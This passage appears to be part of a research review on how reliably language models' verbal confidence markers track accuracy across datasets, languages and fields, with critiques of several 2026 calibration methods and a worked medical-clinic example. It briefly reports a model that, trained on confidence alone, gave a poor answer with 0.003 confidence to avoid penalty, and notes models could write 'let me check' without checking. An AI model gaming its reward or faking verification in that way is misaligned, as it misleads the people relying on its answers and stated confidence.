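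Even the relative stability is doubtful. "Probably" had a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 on Omni-MATH and 0.75 to 0.8 on HLE, so it may have been less informative on the harder questions, but the margins of error on HLE are too wide to be sure.

The study also included a small neural network that used 25 words, the share of hedged sentences, the length of the reasoning and shifts in its emotional tone to predict whether an answer was right. The correlation between prediction and correctness was 0.35 when the network was trained and tested on questions from Omni-MATH, and 0.26 when the same network was tested on HLE. Training on HLE gave correlations of 0.23 on HLE and 0.24 on Omni-MATH. Predicting correctness from a cut-off on the stated percentage gave a correlation below 0.09 on both datasets.

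Adding the other three features to the words did not significantly improve the predictions, so the words seem to carry over better than the percentages. But neither benchmark was entirely new to the method, because Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had chosen the 25 words for their association with lower accuracy on both. They also used equal numbers of right and wrong answers in the test sets, which removes the shift in base accuracy that changes a marker's accuracy.

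The length of the reasoning was a less dependable signal of accuracy across datasets than the words in it. On Omni-MATH, accuracy fell by 3 points for Claude and 6.2 points for DeepSeek-R1 with each additional 1,000 words, but there was no such pattern on HLE.

### Reasoning without any hedge

*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) introduces a method that also looks for signs that the model checked its work. It needs 90 reasoning traces (the text written before the answer) from each model, but no information about which answers were right.

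The method first builds two short lists of general words, one for doubt (such as "possibly" and "maybe") and one for checking (such as "recheck" and "verifying"). Four language models generate candidate words, and the method keeps those that most of the models agree on.

It then adapts the lists to the model under test. It takes every phrase of one to three words that appears in at least nine of the 90 traces. An embedding model, which converts text to numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers, compares each phrase with the two groups of starting words. The method adds phrases that are clearly closer to one group to that group's list and discards the rest. Pandey and colleagues say this requires no manual curation, although they set the cut-offs for each model by inspecting the results.

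For a trace with h hedges and v checking phrases, the hedge-to-verify ratio is

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{h}{v+1}$$

A trace with six hedges and two checking phrases has a ratio of 6/(2 + 1) = 2. With five checking phrases, the ratio would be 6/(5 + 1) = 1. More checking phrases lower the ratio, on the assumption that checking resolves some of the doubt. A trace without hedges has a ratio of 0.

The test covered seven models and three benchmarks: BBH (varied reasoning tasks), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Of 5,455 traces, 1,384 (25.4%) contained no hedge, and 96.1% of those ended in a correct answer. Overall accuracy was about 80%, so traces with at least one hedge were correct about 75% of the time.

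| Model | Traces without a hedge | Share of all traces | Accuracy of those traces | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31 | 4.3% | 90.3% | 75–97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77 | 9.7% | 96.1% | 89–99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 233 | 30.2% | 96.1% | 93–98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 205 | 25.7% | 96.6% | 93–98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 425 | 53.3% | 98.1% | 96–99% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 406 | 50.9% | 94.8% | 92–97% |
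| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 0.9% | 57.1% | 25–84% |

Six of the seven models were above 90%. Gemini's figure is four right answers out of seven, which is too few to reliably estimate the accuracy of its unhedged reasoning. More importantly, the signal was nearly always absent for this model.

Pandey and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's very short reasoning summaries, which yielded few phrases for the lists. But a short list should match fewer hedges, so more traces should have no match. It seems more likely that Gemini's list contained ordinary phrases that occur in almost every summary. Gemini had the loosest cut-off for hedges of all seven models, which fits this explanation.

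One of the researchers also re-examined the 54 unhedged traces that the benchmarks had marked wrong and found only eight clear mistakes by the models. The others involved grading errors, faulty answer keys or ambiguous questions. Correcting for these would raise the accuracy of unhedged traces from 96.1% to 99.4%. The uncorrected figure is still the better one to compare with the overall accuracy of 80%, because nobody rechecked the hedged answers or the unhedged ones marked right.

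### Does the 96% carry over?

Unhedged traces will probably be less accurate on harder questions. The odds of a right answer were about 25 to 1 without a hedge and 4 to 1 overall, a likelihood ratio of about 6. If that ratio held, unhedged traces would be right about 86% of the time on a dataset where the model answers half the questions correctly, but 37% of the time where its overall accuracy is 9%, as on HLE.

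Even a ratio of 6 may be too high for a single model. 60% of the unhedged traces came from Claude and Grok, so the combined figure partly reflects which models hedge least, and those models may also be more accurate.

The paper doesn't report enough to calculate the accuracy of unhedged traces on each benchmark. It lists the errors among them (23 on BBH, 6 on GPQA and 25 on MMLU-Pro) but not the number of unhedged traces on each. If 25.4% of traces were unhedged on every benchmark, accuracy would be about 96% on BBH, 98% on GPQA and 95% on MMLU-Pro. But models probably hedge more on GPQA's difficult questions. If only 50 of its 1,366 traces were unhedged, six errors would mean 88% accuracy.

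Pandey and colleagues tested whether the word lists carry over between datasets by building new lists from 90 traces on MuSR, a dataset of multistep reasoning problems, and using them on the three original benchmarks. They used the new lists in their full score, which combines the ratio with the stated percentage after putting both on a common scale. The average AUROC fell by 0.3 points for six of the models and by 4 points for Gemini. The lists therefore seem to reflect a model's way of writing more than the subject of the questions.

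That does not show that the accuracy carries over. The test questions were the same with both sets of lists, so base accuracy did not change, and AUROC would not have shown the effect if it had. The stated percentage also makes up half of the combined score and doesn't depend on the lists. The test gives no accuracy for traces that the MuSR lists classify as unhedged, which would be useful because a list that misses one hedge can put a doubtful trace in that group.

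Ranking was fairly steady across benchmarks. Averaged over the seven models, the ratio alone had an AUROC of 0.73 on BBH, 0.74 on GPQA and 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, while stated percentages scored 0.74, 0.72 and 0.77. For individual models, the gap between the best and worst benchmark averaged 9 points for the ratio and 8 for the percentages. With so few questions, chance alone would produce a gap of about 6 points, so neither signal was clearly steadier.

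The combination scored higher than either part alone, at 0.78, 0.77 and 0.82, so the hedges and the percentage seem to help detect partly different errors. Its overall average of 0.79 was also higher than the 0.74 of semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy required ten samples per question here.

All these results come from questions with short, easily checked answers. Pandey and colleagues describe the benchmarks as all multiple choice, but a few BBH tasks ask for a number or a sorted list of words. Nobody has tested the method on long answers, such as a medical explanation in which some sentences are right and others wrong.

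The signal also depends on style. A prompt that tells the model to sound decisive could remove the hedges without improving the answers, and a model could write "let me check" without checking anything. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge both risks but did not test them. For Claude, Grok and Gemini, the method uses the company's summary of the reasoning, so a change in how summaries are written could change the number of hedges even if the model stayed the same.

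## Can the instability be repaired?

If a phrase's accuracy changes with the dataset, a developer can change the number attached to the phrase, the phrase itself or the model. All three can reduce error on the kind of question used for fitting. When researchers have tested other datasets, the error has usually fallen there too, but it has often stayed large. Most of those tests concern stated percentages rather than words.

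Two simpler methods haven't solved the problem. The metacognitive prompt didn't make hedging more stable in the four models that received it, and steering a model's activations has so far corrected only stated confidence percentages, and only in small models.

### Fitting a marker table to the model

A marker table can use the values that people give to phrases or values estimated from the model's own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They compiled a table of human ratings for 115 phrases from studies in psychology and decision science, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. In this table, "very likely" means 85% and "possible" means 46%. They then developed VOCAL, which learns a value for each phrase from a model's right and wrong answers.

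VOCAL needs questions with known answers, and Duan and colleagues used 300 from each dataset. The prompt gives the model a list of phrases to work into its answer naturally. An answer can contain several markers, and its confidence c is the average of their values. VOCAL adjusts the values to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all answers:

$$-z\log c - (1-z)\log(1-c)$$

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the loss is small when right answers have values near 1 and wrong answers have values near 0. If every answer contained exactly one marker, the best value for a marker with k right answers out of n would be k/n, its marker accuracy. VOCAL therefore extends the 2025 marker table to answers that combine several phrases.

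Rare phrases have unreliable values, so VOCAL adds a penalty when similar phrases get different ones:

$$\gamma \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(c_i - c_j)^2$$

W is the similarity of two phrases, and γ, set to 0.005, controls the strength of the penalty. Duan and colleagues describe the similarity as semantic, but they calculate it from shared "3-grams", apparently sequences of three letters. By that measure, the opposites "likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six sequences, while the synonyms "likely" and "probably" share none, so the penalty would pull the first pair together and have no effect on the second.

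The fitted tables still ranked answers better than the human table did. The clearest gain was for GPT-4o on GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.41 (worse than random) to about 0.6. Gains elsewhere were smaller. In six comparisons with methods that use the token probabilities of a single answer, VOCAL scored between 0.57 and 0.72 and came first in five.

Duan and colleagues also fitted tables to one model's answers on SciQ and applied them to other models. AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.72, so models seem to use hedges in somewhat similar ways. But the questions came from SciQ both times. Every dataset in the main test also supplied training questions, so the study didn't test transfer between datasets. It shows that a table fitted to a model can be more useful than a human one, but not that the fitted table stays accurate when the questions change.

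### How far to trust a fitted number

Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The table compares human values with those for GPT-4o on SciQ.

| Phrase | Human table | VOCAL |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| "sure" | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |

Duan and colleagues take the differences as evidence that GPT-4o and people mean different things by these phrases. In the last row, "likely" has a value of zero, which would mean that GPT-4o is never right when it uses the word. A more ordinary explanation is that the phrase was rare. If it appeared in three answers and all three were wrong, the best-fitting value would be zero, but the true accuracy could still be as high as 63%. The smoothing is too weak to prevent this because, although "likely" and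 "very likely" share several letter sequences, a single wrong answer among the 300 training answers would outweigh the penalty for a gap that large between their values.

Averaging several markers can also make the value for a single phrase arbitrary, even with plenty of data. Suppose "likely" always appears with "sure", and 60% of those answers are right. Values of 0.6 and 0.6 fit the data, but 0.2 and 1.0 fit equally well because their average is the same.

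The full list of 23 phrases for GPT-4o also has a strange pattern. Every value is a multiple of 1/31, to three decimal places, and eight phrases have the same value, 11/31 or 0.355. These phrases include "because" and "closely tied", which don't express confidence. Eight separately estimated accuracies would almost never coincide like this. The paper calls the values "mean probabilities" without saying what was averaged. They might be averages over 31 fits that each ended at 0 or 1, in which case 0.355 isn't the share of "very likely" answers that were right.

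The two published lists for GPT-3.5-Turbo share only three phrases. One of them, "not completely confident", has a value of 0.003 on the medical dataset MedQA and 0.760 on SciQ. The values are just as erratic within MedQA, where "highly probable" has a value of 1.000 and "highly likely" has 0.008. Noise in the fit could explain both gaps, so the first may not reflect instability between datasets.

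More data improves ranking, with the average AUROC rising from about 0.52 with 100 training questions to 0.60 with 500. Even so, the number of answers behind each value matters to anyone using such a table, and the published lists don't include it.

### Rewriting the hedges

A marker table helps only the people who see it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead change the wording of answers so that a hedge's ordinary meaning fits the answer's chance of being right. Their method, RALC, edits answers after a model has written them, without changing the model.

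RALC starts with a confidence estimate for the original answer. The estimate can come from the wording, which three small language models each score three times, from token probabilities, or from agreement among 20 sampled responses. RALC then corrects the estimate μ with Platt scaling, a curve with two adjustable numbers, w and b:

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. With w = 1 and b = −1, for example, an estimate of 0.85 becomes 0.68. Fitting w and b requires answers already marked as correct or incorrect, and Yeh and colleagues used 30% of each dataset for this.

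RALC then searches a lexicon of phrases. The three scoring models had rated each phrase up to 180 times in sample sentences, and RALC selects the five whose ratings best match the corrected estimate, including how much the ratings vary. Another language model then rewrites the answer with those phrases as a guide, so "this is benign" might become "this is probably benign".

When w = 1, Platt scaling multiplies the odds of every answer by the same factor. Bayes' rule gives this form of correction when only base accuracy changes, but the right factor differs from dataset to dataset. A correction fitted on easy questions will therefore be too mild for hard ones.

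Yeh and colleagues tested this with five open models. They fitted the correction on one dataset and applied it to all three: MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset. The table shows by what percentage the calibration error of the wording fell.

| Source of the estimate | Fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | MMLU | 38 | 21 | 12 |
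| Wording | SQuAD 2.0 | 22 | 43 | 35 |
| Wording | TruthfulQA | 22 | 47 | 40 |
| Token probabilities | MMLU | 47 | 39 | 38 |
| Token probabilities | SQuAD 2.0 | 24 | 51 | 61 |
| Token probabilities | TruthfulQA | 60 | 49 | 42 |
| Agreement of samples | MMLU | 50 | 31 | 34 |
| Agreement of samples | SQuAD 2.0 | 30 | 59 | 50 |
| Agreement of samples | TruthfulQA | 62 | 57 | 45 |

The error fell in every case. When confidence was estimated from the wording, the average reduction was 40% on the dataset used for fitting and 26% on the others. When it was estimated from agreement between samples, the reductions were 51% and 44%. Yeh and colleagues conclude that agreement transfers best, but token probabilities did about as well, with an average reduction of 45% on the other datasets.

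The models were overconfident on all three datasets, so a correction learned on any one of them lowers confidence, which helps on the other two. If a model were underconfident on a new dataset, the same correction would make its hedges worse, but the test includes no such dataset.

The correction fitted on TruthfulQA seems to work better on MMLU than MMLU's own, reducing the error by 62% rather than 50%. Yeh and colleagues explain that when overconfidence on the target dataset is weak, its own correction has little to learn from. But the absolute reductions in their appendix imply that the three MMLU tests started from different errors, of roughly 21, 18 and 33 points. When RALC used agreement, the remaining error on MMLU was about 10 points with its own correction and 12 to 13 with the other two. MMLU's correction left about 22 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 24 on TruthfulQA. One would expect these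 larger errors, since the models answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly but only 56% of those in SQuAD 2.0 and 49% of those in TruthfulQA.

Platt scaling can't improve the ranking of answers, because it keeps them in the same order (as long as w is positive). Improving the ranking requires a better confidence estimate. When RALC used agreement among sampled responses, the AUROC of the wording rose from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU and from 0.50 to 0.59 on SQuAD 2.0, but this requires 20 responses per question.

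The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the three models that rated the lexicon also judged the rewritten answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.85 with human ratings on a separate benchmark, but their prompt already contained some human ratings from the same source. And the results are averages over all the hedges in a dataset, so they don't show whether "probably" itself became steadier.

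### Training the model to state its confidence

Developers can also train a model to report how likely its answer is to be right. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward encourages accurate confidence only if it is highest when the stated confidence c equals the true probability p of a right answer. Rewards with this property are called proper scoring rules.

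The most common one uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between c and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Its average is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is smallest at c = p. If answers are right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 at a stated confidence of 70% and 0.30 at 100%.

A model can also avoid the penalty by giving a bad answer and stating almost no confidence in it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Confidence Before Answering* when they trained a model first for accuracy and then for confidence alone. The model stated a confidence of 0.003 on an ordinary problem about parallel vectors and wrote that it needed more context. Methods that train confidence and accuracy together therefore keep a separate reward for correct answers.

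Four methods from 2026 show how well such training carries over:

- CALIBER, from Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trains a model to state a percentage before its reasoning and another after its answer. The target for the first is the share of the model's sampled attempts at the question that are right. The target for the second is whether this particular answer is right.
- CoCA, from Li and colleagues, trains the model to state its confidence before the answer, which takes about ten tokens. The confidence reward affects only those tokens, and the accuracy reward affects only the answer.
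- CalibSFT, from Wang and colleagues, prepares a model for reinforcement learning. Models that state only a few high values rarely try low ones, so they get little chance to learn when low values are right. CalibSFT first trains the model on examples with a wide range of values. Each target is halfway between the share of attempts that were right and the correctness of the answer. If 30 of 50 attempts succeeded, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, which still averages 0.6.
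- CoCal, from Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trains a small separate network to predict correctness from the model's activations. It needs access to those activations, and it doesn't change the confidence that the model itself states.

The table below shows calibration error, in percentage points, before and after training on only mathematical questions. "Before" is the error of the percentages the model stated without this training.

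| Method and model | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER, 7B model | mathematics | 20.8 | 2.8 |
| | GPQA (graduate science) | 41.9 | 9.3 |
| | TriviaQA | 27.6 | 8.2 |
| | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 72.0 | 29.6 |
| CoCA, Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 52 | 10 |
| | programming | 22 | 16 |
| | factual questions | 58 | 26 |
| CalibSFT with reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 34.4 | 8.6 |
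| | general questions | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| CoCal, Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 50.8 | 10.3 |
| | factual questions | 63.8 | 10.4 |

The methods can't be ranked from these figures, because the models and test questions differ. Still, the error decreased on every kind of question, including those far from the training material. For CALIBER, CoCA and CalibSFT, the error remained higher on new kinds of questions than on mathematics, usually at least twice as high.

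The largest remaining error is CALIBER's on SimpleQA, where the model was right only 5% of the time. A larger, 30-billion-parameter model had an error of 2.5 points on GPQA, almost as low as on mathematics, but 39.9 on SimpleQA. Training thus made confidence respond to difficulty, but not nearly enough when almost every answer was wrong. CALIBER also improved calibration more than ranking. On GPQA, the smaller model's AUROC rose only from 0.584 to 0.585.

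Unexpectedly, CoCA's error on factual questions rose with model size, from 9 points for the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 to 14 for the 3B version and 26 for the 7B version. On programming, the 3B model's error barely fell, from 30 to 28 points.

Reinforcement learning alone can fail to lower a model's confidence enough when questions get harder. In the CalibSFT experiments, Qwen3-8B trained with a Brier reward was 39.1 points less accurate on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Wang and colleagues also tested five versions of reinforcement learning with and without CalibSFT as preparation. The error on general questions ranged from 24 to 48 points without CalibSFT and from 17 to 19 with it. The error was lower for all five versions, which is good evidence that CalibSFT helps, although 17 points is still a large error.

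CoCal had almost the same error on factual questions as on mathematics, which makes it the steadiest method in the table. This is probably because the activations carry information about correctness that the stated percentages leave out, as the experiments with linear probes also suggested. A bias in the version shown may contribute. Its training target is the share of attempts that succeeded when an answer is right, and zero when it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the average target is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This pushes confidence below accuracy, which can offset overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. On the dataset WebQuestions it made the model underconfident, with an average confidence of 44% and an accuracy of 57%. But the bias can't explain most of CoCal's steadiness, because Ni and colleagues also trained a version on plain right-or-wrong targets, and its errors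 on WebQuestions and two other factual datasets were within 4 points of the first version's.

### Training words instead of numbers

In an earlier project, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the wording itself. They taught Llama 2 7B to write passages with confidence statements such as "I am certain that", then used reinforcement learning to reward passages from which a reader could make well-calibrated predictions about related questions. The improvement in calibration carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies. This is encouraging, but the reward depends on the whole passage, and some of the statements contain percentages, so the result doesn't show whether answers with a particular phrase are right equally often in each field.

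Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training Qwen3-8B to state its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high". On general questions, CalibSFT reduced the calibration error from 24.1 points to 20.3 with these words, and from 32.8 to 18.2 with percentages. Words did better than percentages without CalibSFT and slightly worse with it, so there is no sign that they are inherently harder to train. But the three labels were fixed in advance, like the five words Lin and colleagues taught GPT-3. Nobody has yet shown that such training makes the phrases a chatbot chooses freely more stable.

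### Recalibrating in the new field

The most reliable repair is to build a new marker table from graded answers in the field where people will use the model. This brings the error back to the in-distribution level, which was about 8 points in the 2025 study, compared with 18 out of distribution.

The standard error shows how many answers this takes. For a true accuracy p and a 95% margin of error m, the number of uses needed is

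$$n \approx \frac{4p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

| True accuracy of the marker | Uses for a margin of 10 points | Uses for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 144 |
| 80% | 64 | 256 |
| 50% | 100 | 400 |

These figures count uses of one marker. If "probably" appears in 5% of answers, a developer has to ask about 1,280 questions to collect 64 uses. Asking them takes little effort, and only the 64 answers with the marker need grading. For ten markers with accuracies near 80%, a margin of 10 points requires about 640 graded answers. At five minutes each, a specialist would need about 53 hours to grade them for one model in one field, and a new version of the model may use the same phrases differently. By comparison, a marker that appears in a tenth of VOCAL's 300 training answers has 30 uses and a margin of about 15 points.

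Correcting the old table for base accuracy alone takes less work. The developer grades a random sample of answers, regardless of marker, and multiplies each marker's odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old. In the earlier example, where base accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, this would lower the value of "fairly certain" from 95% to 67%. With 100 graded answers, the new base accuracy has a margin of error of 10 points, so the marker's corrected value could be anywhere from 57% to 75%.

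The same 100 answers can be used to correct every marker in the table, including rare ones. But the shortcut assumes that the model still uses each marker in the same share of its right answers, and in the same share of its wrong answers, as before. It can't fix a change in the order of the markers, and the marker studies haven't tested the shortcut.

### Recalibrating without known answers

When nobody can grade a model's answers, its agreement with itself can substitute for grades. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, reduce the number of responses this requires to two per question. One pair gives little information about a single question, because the two responses either agree or don't. Over many questions, however, the share of pairs that agree is an unbiased estimate of average agreement.

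The method starts with a score for the first response, such as its token probability. It then fits a step-shaped curve, which never falls as the score rises, to the share of matching pairs at each score. In use, the model writes one response, and the curve converts that response's score into a confidence. In tests on 36 combinations of model and dataset, the method substantially reduced calibration error with respect to correctness, although the fitting used no correct answers.

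Zollo and colleagues' method of counting how often a second response agrees with the first would also work for confidence markers, though they didn't design it for that. If a model writes "probably" in 200 answers, and a second response to the same question agrees in 150 cases, the marker's internal confidence is about 0.75, with a standard error of 0.03. Liu and Cohan used 21 responses per question to estimate the same kind of quantity.

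The method has a mathematical guarantee that confidence will approach actual agreement as the number of calibration questions n grows. The bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes at least 64 times as many questions. The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the later questions to come from the same distribution. Zollo and colleagues also examined shifts between the two and report that learning the score from agreement, instead of using token probabilities, improves robustness, but the guarantee doesn't cover such shifts. If a developer calibrates a model on contract law and people then ask it about tax law, the developer has to collect new pairs of responses.

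Repeating the procedure on 400 new questions takes only 800 responses and no grading. The harder problem is that agreement and accuracy can diverge. For the consistent but often wrong science answers in Ding's data, confidence that matched agreement perfectly would be at least 28 points too high. New pairs of responses wouldn't reveal this error, so someone would still have to grade at least a sample of the answers.

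## What does the instability mean for medicine, law and other high-stakes uses?

A marker whose accuracy changes does the most damage when people use it to decide which answers to leave unchecked. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to answer staff questions about drugs and symptoms. On the developer's test questions, the model was right 90% of the time, and it wrote "almost certain" in 50% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so answers with that phrase were right 96% of the time. The clinic decides to accept answers marked "almost certain" unchecked and have a clinician review the rest.

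The clinic's own questions are harder. The model gets only 60% of them right, but it uses the phrase at the same rates as before. The table covers 1,000 questions from each source.

| | Developer's questions | Clinic's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 400 |
| Accepted and right | 450 | 300 |
| Accepted and wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 96% | 79% |
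| Sent to a clinician | 530 | 620 |
| Wrong answers among those | 80 | 320 |

The clinic accepts 380 answers and expects about 16 of them to be wrong, but 80 are. The clinician still sees 80% of the wrong answers, the same share as on the developer's questions. However, the model gives four times as many wrong answers, so four times as many are accepted.

How serious this is depends on how bad a missed error is compared with the burden of a review. Suppose a missed error is as bad as 20 reviews, and the clinician catches every error she sees. Skipping a review is then worthwhile only if the answer has less than a 5% chance of being wrong. The expected error rate of 4.3% is just below that limit. At the actual rate of 21%, the 80 errors are as bad as 1,600 reviews, while checking every answer would have taken 380. If a missed error were as bad as 100 reviews, the limit would be 1%, and the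 phrase would not have justified skipping review even on the developer's questions.

The clinic does get one warning sign. "Almost certain" appeared in 47% of answers to the developer's questions but appears in only 38% of answers to its own. If the two usage rates still hold, the clinic can even work out its base accuracy *a* without grading anything:

$$0.38 = 0.5a + 0.2(1-a), \quad\text{so}\quad a = 0.6$$

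But the usage rates may change too. If the model wrote "almost certain" in 40% of its wrong answers to the clinic's questions, the phrase would appear in 46% of all answers, almost as often as before. The same formula would give a base accuracy of 87%, even though 160 of the 460 accepted answers were wrong. A drop in how often a confident phrase appears is a good reason to investigate, but the phrase can become less accurate without one.

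### What people take the phrases to mean

Most readers have no marker table and rely on the ordinary meaning of the words. Liu and Cohan reproduce results from Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of the probabilities people attach to these markers.

| Phrase | Median reading | Middle half of readings |
|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | 0.20 | 0.10–0.30 |
| "about even" | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 |
| "likely" | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 |
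| "probably" | 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 |
| "we believe" | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 |
| "highly likely" | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 |
| "almost certain" | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 |

A typical reader who takes "almost certain" to mean 95% would be about right on the developer's questions but would overestimate the model's accuracy by 16 points at the clinic, and couldn't tell this from the answer.

Readers' disagreement about what a marker means is probably a smaller problem than the variation in its accuracy across datasets. Half of all readings of "likely" fall within a range of 10 percentage points. In the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, the coefficient of variation of a marker's accuracy across datasets averaged 23%, which is a standard deviation of about 16 points for a marker that is right 70% of the time on average. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if readers agreed on what a word meant.

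### Do people adjust when a marker is wrong?

Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study of verbal confidence had people play a game about country capitals with an AI agent called Marvin. Players could rely on Marvin's answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look the answer up later for no points. Each version of the game had 25 players, who learned the outcome after each of 50 rounds.

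In one version, Marvin was always right when it sounded certain and always wrong when it hedged. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. People can therefore learn how a particular system's wording relates to its accuracy if they quickly find out which answers were right.

In a second version, five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong. Players relied on 81% of the confident answers in those rounds, though only 66% were right. Marvin's wording was perfectly reliable in the remaining 30 rounds, but players still made the right choice only 86% of the time. The early mismatches had a less lasting effect in a third version, where five early answers were hedged but right, and players made the right choice 98% of the time in the later rounds.

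A doctor or lawyer usually gets much slower feedback than these players did, and may never learn that an answer was wrong. Marvin started badly and improved, whereas at the clinic a phrase that used to be reliable becomes unreliable. People who have learned to trust a phrase might take even longer to notice the change, but the game did not test this.

Leaving out confidence markers doesn't solve the problem, because people also rely on answers without them. In a separate test without feedback, people relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." about 90% of the time, as often as on openly confident ones.

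Hedges can help people with medical questions. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered such questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. But the benefit depends on which answers are hedged. In the third version of the Marvin game, hedges on right answers led people to look up answers they could have used as given, and they made the right choice in only 66% of the early rounds.

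### Better wording, same decisions

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation if its answer is right. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o-mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. This study also tested how people interpret words, since participants never saw the models' own probabilities.

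When people read the models' usual explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations left out much of the information in those probabilities.

A second experiment varied the explanations, which came in three lengths and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

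Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that words its answers according to its internal probability, by keeping only participants' estimates for answers whose wording happened to match that probability. Calibration and AUROC both improved. But participants, who also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, did not get more of them right.

The likely reason is that participants knew too little to do better on their own. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning is most useful to someone who can act on it, for example by asking a specialist, and participants had no such option. The result may apply more to patients than to doctors.

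The researchers also chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence, which made the set harder than a random sample. The models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Some of the participants' overconfidence may have come from expecting the accuracy they were used to from chatbots, the same mistake the clinic makes.

### Showing percentages instead

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested showing uncertainty with numbers and highlighting instead of words. They randomly assigned 192 people to four groups, and each person answered eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The second saw a single percentage for the whole answer, the third saw a percentage for each step of the argument, and the fourth saw red highlights on words the model had given a low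 probability.

None of the confidence displays reliably made people more accurate. Highlighting single words made them agree with the model more often. Showing percentages for each step made them run fewer web searches and visit the provided links less often. People seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that visible uncertainty will make users careful. Villavicencio and colleagues did not choose answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reproduce what current methods give people. Better scores might have led to better decisions. But if showing a score discourages checking, errors in the score matter more, and a score that was accurate on one dataset can be badly wrong on another.

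### The same questions in another language

A hospital can change the distribution of questions a model receives by serving patients who speak another language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models the same 7,494 MMLU questions in several languages and asked for a confidence marker with each answer. Annotators, or classifiers trained on their labels, sorted the markers into weak, moderate and strong. The table compares the accuracy of all answers with the accuracy of strongly marked answers, both calculated from the published error rates.

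| Language | GPT-4o, all answers | GPT-4o, strong markers | Llama-3.1-8B, all answers | Llama-3.1-8B, strong markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81% | 89% | 59% | 62% |
| French | 76% | 84% | 37% | 37% |
| German | 78% | 85% | 23% | 23% |
| Japanese | 77% | 85% | 31% | 30% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were about 7 or 8 points more accurate than its answers overall, and this advantage stayed roughly the same across languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, strong markers carried almost no information about accuracy in any language. Its strongly worded answers were right 62% of the time in English but only 23% in German, which is about the rate for guessing among four options. Because the subject and format were the same throughout, this is unusually clear evidence that confident wording can persist when accuracy falls sharply. The comparison covers groups of phrases, though, because "I'm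 certain" doesn't have an exact equivalent in every language.

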